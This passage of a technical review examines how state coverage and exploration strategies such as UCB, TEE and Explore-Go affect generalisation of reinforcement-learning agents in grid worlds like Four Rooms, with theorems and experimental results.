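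| | Safe action is better | Risky action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms the agent can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a win from a reachable room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of a bonus from a decoy room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Wins among the sampled outcomes | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Bonuses among the sampled outcomes | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Blanks among the sampled outcomes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last three rows are identical, so counting outcomes cannot show which action is better. To find out, the learner needs more than one sample from the same room, because two samples from one room are both wins with probability 1/32 if the safe action is better and 1/16 if the risky one is. With a huge number of rooms, a small dataset rarely contains such repeats.

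Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, meaning that the data contain every state the agent needs, mixed with others that obscure them. Because an agent that collects its own data cannot visit unreachable decoys, they prove a second theorem for data that come from actual policies. In this case, some states are common in the data although the agent seldom meets them at the relevant step. For a concentrability limit C of at least 64, the number of samples required is at least a constant times the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the last term is 2¹⁰, so this lower bound is never more than a constant times 1,024 samples. With γ at 0.99, the last term is 2¹⁰⁰, and the bound depends on the other two.

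Neither theorem applies to Four Rooms, because both depend on random transitions. Foster and colleagues note that realizability and concentrability are enough when every action has only one possible outcome. Environments with random transitions need a stronger assumption. One option is completeness, which requires that putting any candidate function into the right side of Bellman's equation produces another candidate. Adding a single function to the set can break this property, so a more flexible network does not necessarily satisfy it better. Another option is to keep realizability and require Munos's stricter coefficient, which is at best 156 for a single Four Rooms layout, to be finite.

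Measuring coverage by features instead of states can fail more severely. Foster and colleagues discuss earlier work in which the data cover every direction of the feature space and the features can express the optimal values. Even then, no amount of such data identifies the optimal policy in some processes with only two states.

### Coverage when the agent collects its own data

An agent that explores for itself does not start with a well-spread dataset. A low coverability coefficient means that such a dataset could exist. Xie and colleagues proved that this helps the agent, provided the candidate functions satisfy completeness.

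Their analysis concerns an existing algorithm called GOLF. It keeps every candidate value function that fits the data so far, acts on the one that promises the highest return, and discards candidates that the new data contradict. Suppose each episode has H steps and a total reward of at most 1. With high probability, the regret over T episodes, meaning the total shortfall compared with an optimal policy, is then at most of the order of

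H × √(C_cov × T × log|F|),

leaving out constants and logarithms of T and H. Here C_cov is the coverability coefficient and |F| is the number of candidates. The average shortfall per episode falls with √T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

The proof uses a link between coverability and reachability. At each step of an episode, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. Adding these probabilities over all pairs gives one sum per step, and the coverability coefficient equals the largest of these sums. A pair that the best policy reaches with a probability of one in a million therefore adds only a millionth to the sum. In a deterministic environment with one fixed start, each pair adds either 1 or 0, so the coefficient is the largest number of pairs that the agent can reach at any single step. For one Four Rooms layout, this can be as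 high as 468.

This limits how often the agent can make errors because a state is unfamiliar. Xie and colleagues divide the agent's experience of each state-action pair into an early phase with too little data and a later phase with enough. At each step of the episode, the early phases of all pairs together add at most 2 × C_cov to the regret. In the later phases, past data limit the errors on new visits.

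The expression above is far too pessimistic to serve as a forecast. With 100-step episodes, C_cov = 468 and log|F| as low as 1, it requires 468 million episodes to bring the average shortfall down to 0.1. A more basic limitation is that regret is measured on episodes from the training starts, so an agent that has mastered only the training routes can have regret close to zero.

Unlike raw state counts, coverability does not increase with irrelevant details. If an image's background changes in ways that affect neither rewards nor the relevant dynamics, there can be an enormous number of distinct images, but the coverability coefficient never exceeds the number of relevant states times the number of actions. This does not solve the problem of the white cross, because the theorem assumes that the agent is trained and evaluated in the same process, and the white background appears only in the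 test.

Weaker forms of coverage do not guarantee efficient exploration. Requiring some dataset to cover the optimal policy's visits rules nothing out, because those visits themselves always form such a dataset. Xie and colleagues also considered requiring coverage only of the errors that candidate functions can make in Bellman's equation. They constructed environments with X states where completeness holds and the coefficient measuring this coverage is at most C. Learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum in these environments still takes a number of episodes that grows with the smallest of three quantities: X, an exponential in the episode length H, and an exponential in C. They left open whether coverability would suffice with realizability in place of completeness.

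### The best test policy may be optimal in no training context

So far the target has been a policy that acts optimally in the true environment. But limited training leaves the agent unsure which environment that is, so it can do better with a policy that hedges. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. It learns to read the maps of the training zoos perfectly, so using the map is optimal in each of them. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows, even though reading the map correctly would work better in every individual zoo.

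The paper formalises this as an epistemic POMDP. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) The agent begins with a prior over possible environments and updates it on what it learned in training. Each episode then takes place in one environment drawn from the updated distribution, and the agent must act without being told which. If the prior is right, a policy's expected test return equals its return in this model. The best test policy is therefore the one that does best on average over the environments that remain possible.

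An experiment with images of clothing shows how this differs from ordinary training. The agent guesses what item is in a picture until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. The correct label is always optimal, so DQN learned to give one fixed answer per image. When it misjudged a test image, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. A version that tried the labels in order of confidence performed equally well in training and better on the test.

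Suppose the agent gives three labels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With γ = 0.9, trying them in that order loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.49 points on average, while repeating the first label loses 0.4 × 10 = 4. An agent without memory cannot keep track of which labels it has tried, so its best policy is to choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its original ones, or about 47%, 33% and 19%. Adding the same amount of randomness to every decision does not reproduce this policy, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent is about each image.

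The guarantee for reachable contexts is a special case in which this uncertainty is harmless. If the rewards and transitions are known throughout S_r, they are the same there in every environment that remains possible, so one policy is optimal in all of them for any reachable test. If the test includes states outside S_r, the environments may differ in those states. The paper proves that a policy optimal in many of the possible environments, but not all, can still have an arbitrarily low expected return compared with the best hedging policy.

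To approximate such hedging, the paper trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. On new levels, this method beat PPO in three of the four Procgen games tested and matched it in the fourth. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

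## Small-world experiments that vary how much of the reachable space is visited

The guarantee for reachable contexts assumes a policy that is optimal in every reachable state, and training rarely produces one. The guarantee does not show how much an agent gains from visiting more of the reachable set without learning to act optimally in all of it. Researchers can measure this in a small world by changing how the agent explores while keeping the training contexts fixed. S_r then stays the same, so it cannot explain any difference in test results.

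### The five-by-five grid

Jiang and colleagues varied how much of the reachable space the agent visits in a 25-square grid. Training episodes start at (0, 0), test episodes start at (0, 4), and the goal is at (4, 0). Each step gives a reward of −0.04, except the step that reaches the goal, which gives 2. An episode ends after 250 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. The best training route takes four steps and returns 3 × (−0.04) + 2 = 1.88, and the best test route takes eight steps and returns 1.72. An agent that never reaches the goal gets a return of −10.

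The agent acts in 24 squares with four actions each, so its table has 96 Q-values to learn. Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring with the same Q-learning algorithm. One was ε-greedy. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state, and c sets the strength of the bonus. An action that the agent neglects keeps its large bonus until the agent tries it again.

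For each method, Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of ε or c, with 100 trials of 1,000 episodes per value, and kept the value with the best average test return. Both methods quickly learned an optimal route from the training start. UCB also found the optimal route from the test start, with almost no variation between trials, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse and varied widely.

The square (0, 4) is only four moves from the training start, so all of these agents can reach it. A forecast based on reachability would be the same for both methods, and too optimistic for ε-greedy. Distinguishing the methods requires looking at what the agents did during training.

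### Visiting a state once is not enough

Asking only whether an agent ever visited the test start may not help. Jiang and colleagues' best ε-greedy agent used ε = 0.9, the highest value they tried, so it chose nine out of ten actions at random. They do not report visit counts, but an agent that moves entirely at random with no time limit would spend an average of about four steps per episode on (0, 4), or about 4,000 steps in 1,000 episodes. The ε-greedy agent's count will be lower because it tends slightly towards the goal and has a limit of 250 steps, but it is very unlikely to have missed the square.

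The best UCB agent, with c = 45, hardly pursued the reward in training either. After 10,000 steps, an action tried 100 times in some state gets a bonus of 13.7, and one tried 110 times gets 13.0. No true Q-value exceeds 2, so the agent mostly takes whichever action it has tried least. Both agents explored nearly all the time and differed mainly in how evenly they spread their attempts.

Visiting state-action pairs evenly matters because each visit changes the table only a little. The learning rate was 0.05/√t, so an update at step 10,000 closes 0.05% of the gap between an entry and its target. Q-learning also passes reward information back only one step per update, and the test start is eight moves from the goal, so one rarely tried pair along the way can delay learning in the states before it.

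Jiang and colleagues support this with an existing bound on Q-learning with a table. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of steps that suffices to bring every Q-value within η of the optimum is

1 / (μ_min(1 − γ)⁵η²) + t_mix / (μ_min(1 − γ)).

Here μ_min is the share of time the agent spends on its least visited state-action pair, and t_mix measures how long it takes before the agent's starting state stops affecting where it is likely to be. If μ_min falls to a tenth of its value and t_mix stays the same, the bound becomes ten times larger. The agent returns to (0, 0) after every episode, so it visits nearby pairs most often and their value estimates converge first. This would explain how an agent can perform perfectly in training but fail from the test start.

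The bound gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. With γ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and perfectly even visits, the first term alone is nearly a billion steps, while the experiment allowed at most 250,000.

More recent work on exploration also finds that coverage is too coarse a measure in small worlds. *SUN* (2026) compares several exploration methods by coverage and by entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits. In its grid worlds, every method reached full coverage, but their entropies differed substantially. For example, if two agents visit the same four states, one that divides its time equally among them has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that spends 97% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of about 0.24 bits.

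*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) collected replay buffers in grid worlds made of rooms and then trained agents on those buffers. The results depended on whether a buffer included data from distant rooms, and also on how its data was divided among the starting area, the corridors and those rooms.

Two agents with identical visits could still differ at test time, because their algorithms may learn different amounts from each visit. Jiang and colleagues also tested Sarsa(λ), which explores with ε-greedy but updates the whole path so far at every step. It did better from the test start than ε-greedy Q-learning, though worse than UCB and with much more variation. A policy-gradient method, which also learns from whole trajectories, performed between ε-greedy Q-learning and Sarsa(λ). Jiang and colleagues suggest that whole-path updates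 help because a single good trajectory carries the reward back to rarely visited states at once.

They repeated the comparison on a seven-by-seven grid, keeping the starting square the same but adding wind during the test. The wind blows the agent two squares off course with a probability of 40%. The results were similar, with more variation for every method. Strictly speaking, the test states are new, since a state must determine what happens next and the wind changes that. Exploration still helped, presumably because moving towards the goal remains a good choice in most squares.

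### More and less exploration in Four Rooms

Unlike a table, a neural network might already give good values for squares the agent has not visited, in which case extra exploration would be wasted. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer tested this with DQN in Four Rooms. They trained on 40 contexts for 500,000 steps and lowered the exploration rate ε linearly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 500,000 steps. The replay buffer kept every step, and they ran each schedule with 100 random seeds.

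One can calculate from the schedules how many random actions each agent took. The last column shows that number divided by 18,720, the upper limit on reachable state-action pairs.

| Steps over which ε fell | Random actions in the whole run | Random actions per reachable pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 30,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | about 55,000 | 2.9 |
| 200,000 | about 104,000 | 5.6 |
| 300,000 | about 154,000 | 8.2 |
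| 500,000 | about 253,000 | 13.5 |

The reachable and unreachable test sets form 40 matched pairs. The two contexts in each pair share a goal, starting square and heading, but the unreachable one has a doorway arrangement that never occurred in training.

Training return was much the same for all five schedules, but the policies differed in quality. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer checked the agent's preferred action in every reachable state and found that it was optimal in a larger share of states the more the agent had explored. Scores on the reachable test set also rose with exploration.

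Scores on the unreachable test set also rose with exploration. No agent's buffer could have contained these states, so the agents must have learned something from the reachable states that carried over to new floor plans.

The share of reachable states in which the agent acts optimally seems to predict the test score well here, although the two are only loosely connected. A needless turn counts as an error in that state but doesn't reduce the undiscounted return if the agent still reaches the goal, while two wrong turns can be enough to make an agent spin for ever. The pattern did not hold in a later Four Rooms comparison. *Training on More Reachable Tasks for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) found that the agent that acted optimally in more of the reachable states scored lower on both test sets.

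### Changing how often the agent replays each pair

A slower schedule changes both which state-action pairs enter the buffer and how much of the data each pair makes up. To separate these effects, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer kept the schedule the same and changed how DQN samples from the buffer. Normally DQN draws stored steps at random, so a pair the agent has met 5,000 times comes up 1,000 times as often as one it has met five times. In the uniform version, every distinct pair in the buffer is equally likely to come up.

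The uniform version learned slightly more slowly, so both versions ran for 1 million steps, with ε falling over the first 500,000. With normal sampling, test performance began to decline after about 500,000 steps. With uniform sampling, it kept improving, and the agent did better than the normally sampled one on every measure except training return.

The decline is a problem for forecasts based on explored coverage, which can never fall. The agent with normal sampling did worse in new contexts at the end of the run than halfway through, even though it had seen at least as much by the end. But the share of varied data among the steps it learned from had fallen. Random actions made up 50.5% of all steps taken by the halfway point and only about 26% by the end.

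The density ratio does capture this. Suppose a tenth of the steps on a test route fall on a pair that the agent tried once in 1 million steps. If the buffer holds the whole run, the ratio under normal sampling is 0.1 ÷ 0.000001 = 100,000. If the buffer contains all 18,720 pairs and the agent samples them uniformly, the ratio is 1,872. Uniform sampling also gives less weight to the pairs on the training routes, which may be why it didn't improve training return.

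### Which part of the network holds the benefit

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer examined the parts of trained agents' networks to find out which ones benefit from exploration. Three convolutional layers process the picture of the grid by detecting local patterns. A fully connected layer then turns the result into 512 numbers, and further layers turn these into Q-values. The 512 numbers are a representation, the network's internal description of a state. If a representation is similar for all states that require the same action, the later layers can treat those states alike.

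The experiment had four steps.

1. Take agents trained with the fastest schedule (50,000 steps) and the slowest (500,000 steps).
2. Freeze the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, so that further training cannot change them.
3. Replace everything after them with a single new linear layer, which has only 512 × 3 + 3 = 1,539 adjustable numbers.
4. Train the new layer for up to 4,000 steps without exploration, starting from a buffer of near-optimal routes through the training contexts.

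Agents with the slowest schedule produced the routes in the initial buffer, whichever agent supplied the frozen layers. The new layer therefore learned from narrow data in either case, and a large difference in test scores would have to come from the frozen layers.

The rebuilt agents quickly recovered the original agents' training return. They also recovered the original test scores, so the agents with layers from the slowest schedule again did better on both test sets. The agents did not recover in this way when Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer froze only the convolutional layers and retrained the first fully connected layer too. They concluded that the original agents had generalised differently because they had learned different representations.

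This is more convincing for unreachable contexts than for reachable ones. The slow schedule had trained the frozen layers on a wide range of reachable states, and those layers may have stored what to do in each of them. A new output layer could then use this to do well on the reachable test set, without the agent having learned any general rule. The layers could not have stored what to do in the unreachable contexts, because those doorways never occurred in training.

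The recovery also implied that the original network was larger than necessary, so Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer repeated the main experiment with the shortened network. The smaller network chose optimal actions in more of the reachable states and scored higher on both test sets, and the difference between the fastest and slowest schedules shrank a little. The researchers suggest that a smaller network overfits less. A forecast would therefore have to account for the network as well as the data.

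### Is the benefit representation learning?

Jiang and colleagues argued that exploration helps in ways that go "beyond representation learning", and they used a table in their grid experiment because a table has no representation to learn. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer presented their frozen-layer result as in apparent contrast to this view.

Jiang and colleagues extend their argument to networks with a simplified version of Bigfish, a Procgen game in which the agent eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. In training, the agent can reach a small fish quickly by going straight up, or more slowly by going down and then right. In the test, it starts somewhere else, and going straight up leads into a big fish. After one step, though, it can reach a state that is also on the longer training route. An agent that explored that route has learned to turn right there. If it practised only the quick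 route, its data fit the rule "go up" just as well as "avoid the big fish".

They acknowledge that real test states need not match training states exactly, and that a network may map similar states to similar representations. Exploration could then help even if the test state is unreachable, because the agent has visited a state with a similar representation, so their account already relies on the representation.

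In their 2024 paper on Explore-Go, Weltevrede and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two views. Exploration can take an agent into situations it has not yet learned to handle, such as the far rows of the five-by-five grid. It can also show the agent new versions of a familiar situation, such as the same arm of the cross-shaped world in a different colour. Weltevrede and colleagues read Jiang and colleagues as describing the benefit of new situations, and argue that new versions of familiar ones encourage the network to ignore irrelevant details, which is a form of representation learning. In later work, they still attribute the benefit in unreachable contexts only "in part" to representation learning.

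The gain in the five-by-five grid cannot come from a better representation, because the table has none. In Four Rooms, the agent never visited the states in the new floor plans, so stored values for those states cannot explain its gain on them. The cause is unclear only for the reachable test set in Four Rooms, where both explanations predict a gain. Training a table on the same replay buffers and scoring it on the reachable set would show how well an agent can do with stored values alone.

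A coverage figure means different things depending on whether the agent can reach the test states during training. If it can, visiting them can directly cause success. Otherwise, visits to other states help only through the network's generalisation, so two different networks with the same coverage could perform very differently.

### How far the results carry

The Four Rooms results are good evidence that exploration caused the higher test scores, because the training contexts and algorithm stayed the same and only the exploration schedule changed. The evidence about coverage is less direct, because Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer counted the states in which the policy was optimal but did not report what fraction of the reachable pairs each schedule had visited. They also describe training on one fixed set of 40 contexts. If all 100 seeds shared that set, the confidence intervals reflect variation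 between training runs but not variation from the choice of contexts.

Neither experiment included a forecast of test performance. Jiang and colleagues chose ε and c by looking at the test return, which someone deploying an agent cannot do. This let ε-greedy perform as well as it could, so the comparison with UCB is fair, but the experiment does not show how to choose a good setting in advance. Across the five schedules in Four Rooms, more exploration went with higher scores, but only in that one environment. Predicting the success rate in another would require a rule that links coverage to scores, fitted in some environments and tested in others.

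These experiments are also hard to scale up. In Four Rooms, 500,000 steps average about 27 per reachable state-action pair, but Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer describe it as a relatively simple world and leave harder benchmarks to future work. Jiang and colleagues went on to Procgen with an exploration algorithm called EDE, but nobody can list the reachable states there.

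## Experiments on test states that training could not reach

In the 2023 Four Rooms experiments, agents that explored more also scored higher on floor plans they could never have visited. The share of test states seen in training was zero for every agent on these floor plans, so it cannot predict which agents score higher. In 2024, Weltevrede and colleagues tried to explain why exploration still helped and to increase the benefit, starting with the coloured cross.

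### Four colours and a white background

The cross lies on a five-by-five grid, with the goal at its centre. The agent sees a colour image of the whole grid and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and episodes last at most 20 steps. In the four training contexts, the agent starts at the ends of the four arms, on blue, green, red and magenta backgrounds. The four test contexts have the same starting positions but a white background.

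The counts below assume that the cross spans the grid, so each arm is two squares long and the agent can act on eight squares. With four colours, that makes 32 reachable states, of which the best training routes pass through eight.

| | On the best routes | In all reachable states |
|---|---|---|
| States | 8 | 32 |
| Different best actions found with each colour | 1 | 4 |
| States where a rule based only on colour is right | 8 of 8 | 8 of 32 |

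Colour alone determines the right move on the best routes, but across all 32 states only the arm the agent is in determines it. A policy that looks only at colour makes the same move everywhere on white, so it would solve one of the four test contexts, the one where that move leads to the centre.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO for 50,000 steps with and without Explore-Go, using 100 random seeds for each. In this experiment, Explore-Go starts every training episode with up to eight random actions, and PPO continues from the resulting state. Two of the four actions at the end of an arm lead to a neighbouring arm, so a few random moves are enough to spread the starting states over the cross.

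Both agents learned to solve the training contexts almost perfectly, though Explore-Go took longer. On white backgrounds, ordinary PPO did not succeed consistently, and Explore-Go did significantly better. The researchers speculate that this is due to the greater variety of starting states.

A network can be trained on all 32 states without learning the right rule. The policy network here has about 20,000 adjustable numbers, easily enough to store a separate action for each state, and it could do that without learning a sensible action for white. The improvement suggests that training tended towards the simpler rule, which ignores colour.

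White is also an easier test than it seems. In a white image, the red, green and blue channels are all fully on in the background. The red channel is therefore identical to that of a red image with the agent on the same square, and likewise for green and blue. An agent that has explored every arm in every colour has already seen each channel of every white image. A grey background would have been a harder test, because its channel values never occur in the training backgrounds.

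### Extra states as implicit data augmentation

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a classifier trained on both versions is less likely to rely on which way the cat is facing. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that exploration does something similar implicitly. A square on the northern arm with a green background is like a recoloured copy of the same square with a blue background, and the best action is the same in both.

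Ordinary augmentation requires knowing which alterations leave the right answer unchanged. Exploration does not, because the agent finds the altered copies by moving around. However, the agent has to learn the right action in them itself.

The formal version groups states by their optimal action. Let z(x) be the group of state x. The grouping must satisfy

z(x) = z(y) implies π\*(x) = π\*(y),

where π\* is an optimal policy. This is known as a π\*-irrelevance abstraction, since it discards only details that are irrelevant to the optimal action. Putting every state in a group of its own would also satisfy the condition, but the useful grouping here is the coarsest one, with one group per action. In the cross, it gives four groups of eight states, each containing two squares in four colours. The best routes include only two states from each group, and both have the same colour.

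The hypothesis is that generalisation to unreachable states improves specifically when the network trains on more states from the same group. More varied members of a group share fewer irrelevant features, so the network has fewer shortcuts to learn.

The number of visited states does not measure how much of the spurious correlation remains in an agent's data. Suppose one agent has visited the outer square of every arm in every colour, and another has visited two whole arms in every colour. Both have visited 16 of the 32 reachable states. A rule based only on colour can be right in at most a quarter of the first agent's visited states but in half of the second agent's, so the second agent's data retain more of the spurious correlation.

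It is less clear how well the analogy carries over to Four Rooms. There are only three actions, so the group for "move forward" contains states with different floor plans, goals and positions, not just recoloured copies of one state. Weltevrede and colleagues respond that augmentation has helped in other settings even when the altered examples did not resemble real data, as with random crops of an image. A benefit in Four Rooms is therefore plausible, but it has to be tested by experiment.

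In some tasks, there is also little that a policy can safely ignore. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues point out in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* that no policy that is invariant to how the task looks can adequately solve the Procgen game Maze. The picture shows where the walls are, and a policy that ignores them cannot find its way. The doorways in Four Rooms matter for the same reason. The network would have to learn from extra states how to use the doorways, which is harder than learning to disregard a background colour.

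### How targets go wrong in rarely visited states

An augmented example helps only if its target is correct. In Q-learning, the target is bootstrapped, so it may be wrong if the agent has rarely visited the next state.

Take the Four Rooms state ten actions from the goal, where the right first action is worth 0.914 and a needless turn 0.895. Suppose the agent makes the needless turn while exploring. In the state it lands in, turning back is worth 0.904 and turning further away is worth 0.886. The agent has never tried turning further away there, and its network happens to guess 0.93. Q-learning uses the highest estimate, so the target for the first turn becomes

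0.99 × 0.93 = 0.921.

This is higher than 0.914, so if the network fits the target, the agent will prefer the needless turn. The error also spreads, because the targets for earlier states now use 0.921. Since the formula takes the highest estimate, overestimates are more likely to enter the targets than underestimates.

The agent could correct the mistake by taking the actions it values most. It would turn, turn again because it estimates the value of that action at 0.93, and learn that the second turn is worth less. But exploration often picks other actions, so an agent can pass through this state many times without testing the estimate its target depends on. Weltevrede and colleagues add that testing the action once may not be enough, because its value depends on the estimate for the next state, and so on.

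Wrong targets can still help. If an agent in the cross learns the wrong action for a few combinations of colour and square, colour no longer predicts the action perfectly, which weakens the old shortcut. But to fit these errors, the network has to learn a new spurious correlation, that a certain square needs a different action on a certain background. Which effect is stronger depends on the environment.

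In Four Rooms, adding random steps to DQN's replay buffer slightly raised the score on unreachable contexts but also increased the average value error over the reachable states. The random steps made up a small fraction of the buffer, and training return hardly changed.

### How Explore-Go works

Explore-Go is meant to add varied states without adding bad targets. It changes only how the agent collects its data. Each training episode goes as follows.

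1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a fixed maximum K.
2. Take k steps of pure exploration, which means trying to see new states while ignoring the task's reward. The simplest way is to act at random.
3. Leave these steps out of the main agent's training data.
4. Treat the current state as the start of the episode. If the agent has a memory, reset it.
5. Let the main agent act as usual until the episode ends, and train it on these steps.

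The random length spreads the new starting states more evenly. Every new start is reachable because the reachable set is closed, so the method does not need a list of reachable states. There is no exploration phase at test time.

From each new start, the main agent tries to solve the task. As training goes on, it increasingly follows its own best policy, so it tests the actions it rates highest and corrects its estimates of their value. This is the main difference from an agent that explores throughout the episode, which may pass through the same state without ever trying to reach the goal from it.

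It also lets Explore-Go work with on-policy methods such as PPO, because every step they train on still comes from the current policy and only the distribution of starting states changes.

Explore-Go discards the experience from its exploration phase. With K = 50, this phase lasts 25 steps on average, unless it ends early. If the trained agent then needs 25 steps to reach the goal, half of all steps in the environment are discarded. Weltevrede and colleagues count these steps in their comparisons, so Explore-Go trains on less data than the methods it is compared with for the same number of steps. A larger dataset therefore cannot explain its better results.

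### Four ways of exploring in Four Rooms

In their 2026 study, Weltevrede and colleagues compared four DQN agents over 8 million steps, with 20 seeds each. They trained the agents on 200 contexts in Four Rooms and tested them on 200 that training could not reach, which had new doorways, goals and starting positions.

All four agents received the 1/√N bonus for unfamiliar actions, but only the first time they took an action in a given state within an episode. N counts over all of training. DQN learned separate values for future rewards and future bonuses, then picked the action with the highest sum of the reward value and the bonus value multiplied by a weight β.

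| Agent | Weight β on the bonus | Steps that enter the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.01 | All |
| DQN with more exploration | 0.5 | All |
| TEE | A different fixed value for each of 50 parallel workers, from about 0.03 to 0.45 | All |
| Explore-Go | Bonus only for up to 50 steps, then 0.01 | Those after the exploration phase |

TEE stands for temporally equalised exploration. It is one component of EDE, the exploration algorithm that Jiang and colleagues built for Procgen. Several copies of the agent collect data in parallel, and each keeps the same appetite for exploration from beginning to end. In this study, the weight for worker i, counting from 0 to 49, was

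βᵢ = 0.5 × 0.9^(1 + 25i/49).

Even the least exploratory worker therefore gave the bonus about three times as much weight as ordinary DQN did. The researchers left out the other parts of EDE that improve exploration to isolate the effect of exploring continuously, so the comparison does not show how well the full algorithm would have done.

They tracked return, explored coverage, buffer coverage and value error. TEE explored a larger fraction of the reachable state-action pairs than Explore-Go but scored lower on the unreachable contexts. Its value error was also significantly larger than Explore-Go's and fell only slowly to about the level of ordinary DQN.

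Raising β to 0.5 had a similar result. The agent explored more state-action pairs and its buffer held a wider range of states, but its values did not become more accurate. It learned more slowly than Explore-Go and generalised worse. In both comparisons, the agent with more explored coverage was the one that generalised worse.

The researchers' tuning results support the same conclusion. For ordinary DQN, they tried β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 in combination with other settings, and kept the combination that did best on a separate set of unreachable contexts. That combination used β = 0.01, the lowest value tried. However, the agent with β = 0.5 used the other settings chosen for β = 0.01, which may have put it at some disadvantage.

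Explore-Go also improved PPO's score on unreachable contexts, although it lowered PPO's training return. Choosing between the agents by training return would therefore also have picked the worse one. Later experiments extended the method to ViZDoom and simulated robots.

### Does value error explain the difference?

Weltevrede and colleagues propose that generalisation depends on both coverage and the accuracy of the values in the covered states, but they say their results "do not fully isolate or prove" a trade-off between the two.

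One reason is that Explore-Go differs from TEE in where episodes start, which steps enter the buffer and how much of the buffer comes from attempts to solve the task. Any of these differences could improve generalisation directly, with the lower value error as a side effect. For example, an agent that practises from many starting points may learn a better representation of routes to the goal, which could both make its value estimates more accurate and help it in new floor plans.

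A narrower comparison kept the Explore-Go procedure but also stored the exploration steps in the buffer. Value error rose and the score on unreachable contexts fell. This is stronger evidence that the exploration steps themselves do harm, because starting states were chosen the same way. But these steps also took up space in a fixed-size buffer, leaving less room for attempts to solve the task. The lower score could come from bad targets, the loss of useful data, or both.

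The two measures also rank the agents differently. Adding random steps to the buffer gave DQN more varied states, a larger value error and a slightly higher test score, a change whose direction only coverage predicted. Value error ranked TEE and Explore-Go correctly, but explored coverage put them in the wrong order. Forecasting test scores would require knowing how much lost accuracy a given gain in coverage can offset, and four agents in one environment are too few to estimate that.

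Researchers could separate the effect of seeing more states from the effect of more accurate targets by training identical networks on the optimal values in Four Rooms, which a computer can calculate, instead of on Q-learning's targets. They could vary how many reachable states each network sees, and separately add errors of a chosen size to the values. If accuracy matters in its own right, networks that see the same states should do worse on new floor plans as the errors grow.

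### How the explanation changed

The explanation for why Explore-Go works changed considerably between 2024 and 2026. The first paper, from June 2024, recommended training the agent to act optimally in as many reachable states as possible, even when the test states are unreachable. In October 2024, Weltevrede and colleagues instead credited the number of reachable tasks on which the agent trains. They wrote in the abstract that "this, and not the increased exploration, is responsible for the improved generalisation".

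The evidence for that claim came from the small Four Rooms grid, with 40 training contexts, 120 reachable test contexts and 120 unreachable ones. TEE used random actions here instead of a bonus. Its ten workers had exploration rates of

εᵢ = (i/9)^0.1, for i from 0 to 9.

One worker therefore never acted at random, while the other nine did so at least 80% of the time. The researchers chose this version because it explored the most of those they tried. Compared with Explore-Go, it covered more state-action pairs, kept a more varied buffer, and preferred an optimal action in a larger share of the reachable states. Even so, Explore-Go scored significantly higher on both test sets.

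The location of the mistakes may explain this. Suppose one agent is right in 95% of states, with its mistakes scattered at random. A ten-step route then has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes. Another agent is right in only 90% of states, but it solves more tasks because all its mistakes are in states that its own routes avoid. Explore-Go may produce agents like the second, because it trains them on whole routes from many starting points.

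In May 2025, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues shifted the emphasis to accurate values in a revised version titled *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation*. Its abstract attributes the gain to wider coverage combined with a more accurate value function, rather than to the number of tasks, as before. The 2026 version keeps this explanation and adds the caveat about the trade-off.

The October 2024 version already proposed that wrong targets do harm, but its results fit that explanation awkwardly. Bad targets would be expected to make TEE choose wrong actions in more states, but it chose them in fewer. The explanation and the result can both be true, since an agent can have inaccurate values and still rank its actions correctly. The later versions do not resolve the question, because they report value error instead of the share of states with an optimal action. They also use more training contexts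 and a different way of exploring, so TEE may no longer have chosen optimal actions in more states.

One measure, the success rate on reachable test contexts, did rank the agents correctly in October 2024. Explore-Go beat TEE on both reachable and unreachable contexts. Someone who can place an agent in arbitrary states of its training tasks could measure this success rate before deployment, without knowing any optimal values. It would test what the agent can do from states it could have visited, but the evidence that it also predicts success in unreachable ones is still a single comparison in a small grid.

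## Larger benchmarks, where reachability is argued and not counted

Researchers can list every reachable state in Four Rooms, but not in a game that the agent sees as images or for a robot whose joints can take any angle. In those cases, they argue that a test task is unreachable if it has a new feature that no action can produce, such as a new goal position.

This argument shows that the test states are new, but not how much they differ from the training states or how many reachable states the agent visited. The experiments in this section show that varying the training states often raises test scores. They are weaker evidence about coverage, because hardly any of the studies measured it and each method also changed something besides coverage.

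### A maze with a new goal

In My Way Home, a scenario in the first-person game ViZDoom, the agent sees only what is in front of it as it searches a maze for a green vest. Weltevrede and colleagues (2026) put the vest in one of four positions during training and one of 14 other positions in the test. The agent cannot move the vest, so they classified every test task as unreachable.

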